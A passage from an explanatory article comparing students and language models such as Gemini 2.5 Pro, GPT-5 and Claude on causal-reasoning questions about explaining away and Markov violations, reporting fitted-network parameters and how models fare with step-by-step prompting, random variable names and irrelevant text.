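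The paper gives two figures for the students' explaining away, −0.00 and 0.09. The second is about right. Dettki (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same data, reports .099, or 10 points on the 0–100 scale, and a Markov violation of 10 points. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, also report about .1 for the students' explaining away. They conclude that most models explain away strongly and treat the two causes as independent, while a minority make the same errors as people.

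The fitted networks in the thesis show where much of the difference comes from. The table lists some of these networks and the amount of explaining away each implies.

| | Background rate | Causal strength | Base rate of causes | Implied explaining away, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .002 | .98 | .48 | 51 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | .03 | .88 | .45 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | .19 | .74 | .46 | 28 |
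| Students | .24 | .63 | .53 | 19 |
| GPT-3.5 | .61 | .44 | .73 | 2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answers as if each cause nearly always works and nothing else produces the effect. The students left more room for causes that the story didn't mention. Neither assumption is wrong, because the questions don't say whether to consider other causes. The right standard for the students is therefore the 19 points of explaining away that their own network implies, not Gemini's 51. They showed 10 points, about half of what they should have.

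The students' average answers were also more consistent with one another than those of many models. Dettki fitted a network to the answers to ten of the eleven questions, used it to predict the remaining one, and repeated this for each question. A score of 1 means perfect prediction. The students scored .94, which only 12 of the 29 model settings in this comparison matched or beat. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored .998, and the worst model, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored .28. The students' score benefits from averaging over 48 people, which smooths out individual mistakes.

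### Step-by-step reasoning, random names and irrelevant text

Dettki and colleagues changed the questions in three ways to see whether the models' good results would survive.

The first change was to ask the models to reason step by step before giving a number. This helped the weaker models most. The correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers and the students' rose from .34 to .85, about the highest that any model reached. According to the thesis, the share of model settings that explained away more than the students rose from 79% to 85%. But GPT-4o and o3-mini, which already explained away strongly, did so slightly less, and Claude 3.5 Haiku violated the Markov condition more strongly. In Rehder's experiments with pairs of economies, by contrast, people who had to justify their choices aloud made no fewer errors.

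The second change replaced the variables' names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig", so that the models could not use knowledge of economics or weather. Most models answered much as before. GPT-4 became more consistent, and its prediction score rose from .63 to .93. With the original stories, the network that best fit its answers gave one cause a strength of .13 and the other .90, but with random names both had a strength of .81. The real words had apparently made its answers less consistent. Claude 3.5 Haiku became less consistent with random names, and its score fell from .69 to .37.

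The third change did more damage. It added irrelevant text, either dummy Latin or sentences from another story, such as a remark about interest rates in a question about humidity.

| Prediction score | Original question | With irrelevant text | With irrelevant text, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .998 | .99 | .98 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | .96 | .85 | .97 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | .85 | .66 | .90 |

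Markov violations also became more common with the extra text but were still smaller than the students'. Nobody has given people the versions with random names or irrelevant text, so it is unknown whether these changes disrupt the models' judgements more than people's.

### How far the results reach

The models in these studies date from March 2023 (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) to August 2025 (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1). No published study seems to have tested later models on the same questions. Newer models generally did better, but size and reasoning effort mattered too. At minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, did about as badly as GPT-3.5.

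All the questions concern a common-effect network. People's Markov violations are larger and more consistent in chains and common-cause networks, but Dettki and colleagues leave those networks for future work. A model that treats two causes as independent might still change its estimate of a cough because of a rash, even when the virus that causes both is known to be present.

The models may also produce the right pattern by recognising a familiar exercise, without working anything out. Explaining away is a standard textbook topic, usually taught with a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off, and the models' training text very probably includes such examples. Random names don't rule this out, because the form of the question stays the same. Dettki adds that developers may have trained some models on abstract puzzles of this kind. The companies don't publish their training data,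 so outsiders can't check.

Language models do less well on other tests of causal reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on everyday causal reasoning. People were right 71% of the time on average, the models tended to make similar errors, and small changes in wording could make both fail. For *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025), Carro and colleagues wrote 1,000 medical scenarios with too little information to show that a possible cause had any effect. Every model they tested inferred causes anyway. These scenarios require the model to judge whether there is a causal arrow at all, whereas the common-effect questions state the arrows and the model only has to follow them.

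### What the students may have assumed

The newer models show that the story's wording doesn't force a reader into the errors. They also make it less likely that the errors come from how people write about causes, since the models learned from that writing. This second inference is weaker because developers also train models on reasoning problems, which could have removed errors the models learned from that writing.

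The students' higher background rate is a reasonable reading of the story, and with it they should explain away by 19 points rather than 50. But their Markov violation would be an error at any background rate.

A single further assumption can account for both errors. Suppose the students thought each cause was 10 points more likely when the other was present, which is the size of their Markov violation. If the strengths and background rate in their fitted network stay the same, the probability of one cause given the effect is .73 when the other cause is absent and .63 when it is present. The students showed the same 10-point difference. The calculation is rough, because Dettki fitted the network on the assumption that the causes were independent. But it suggests that the students explained away correctly, given a mistaken belief that the causes tend to occur together.

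Most of the newer models lack the students' belief that the causes are linked. The students probably linked them for a more general reason than hunches about particular topics, since Rehder and Waldmann counterbalanced the stories. The rich-get-richer principle, the mutation sampler and doubt about the network all predict such a link, and the models' answers can't show which explanation is right.
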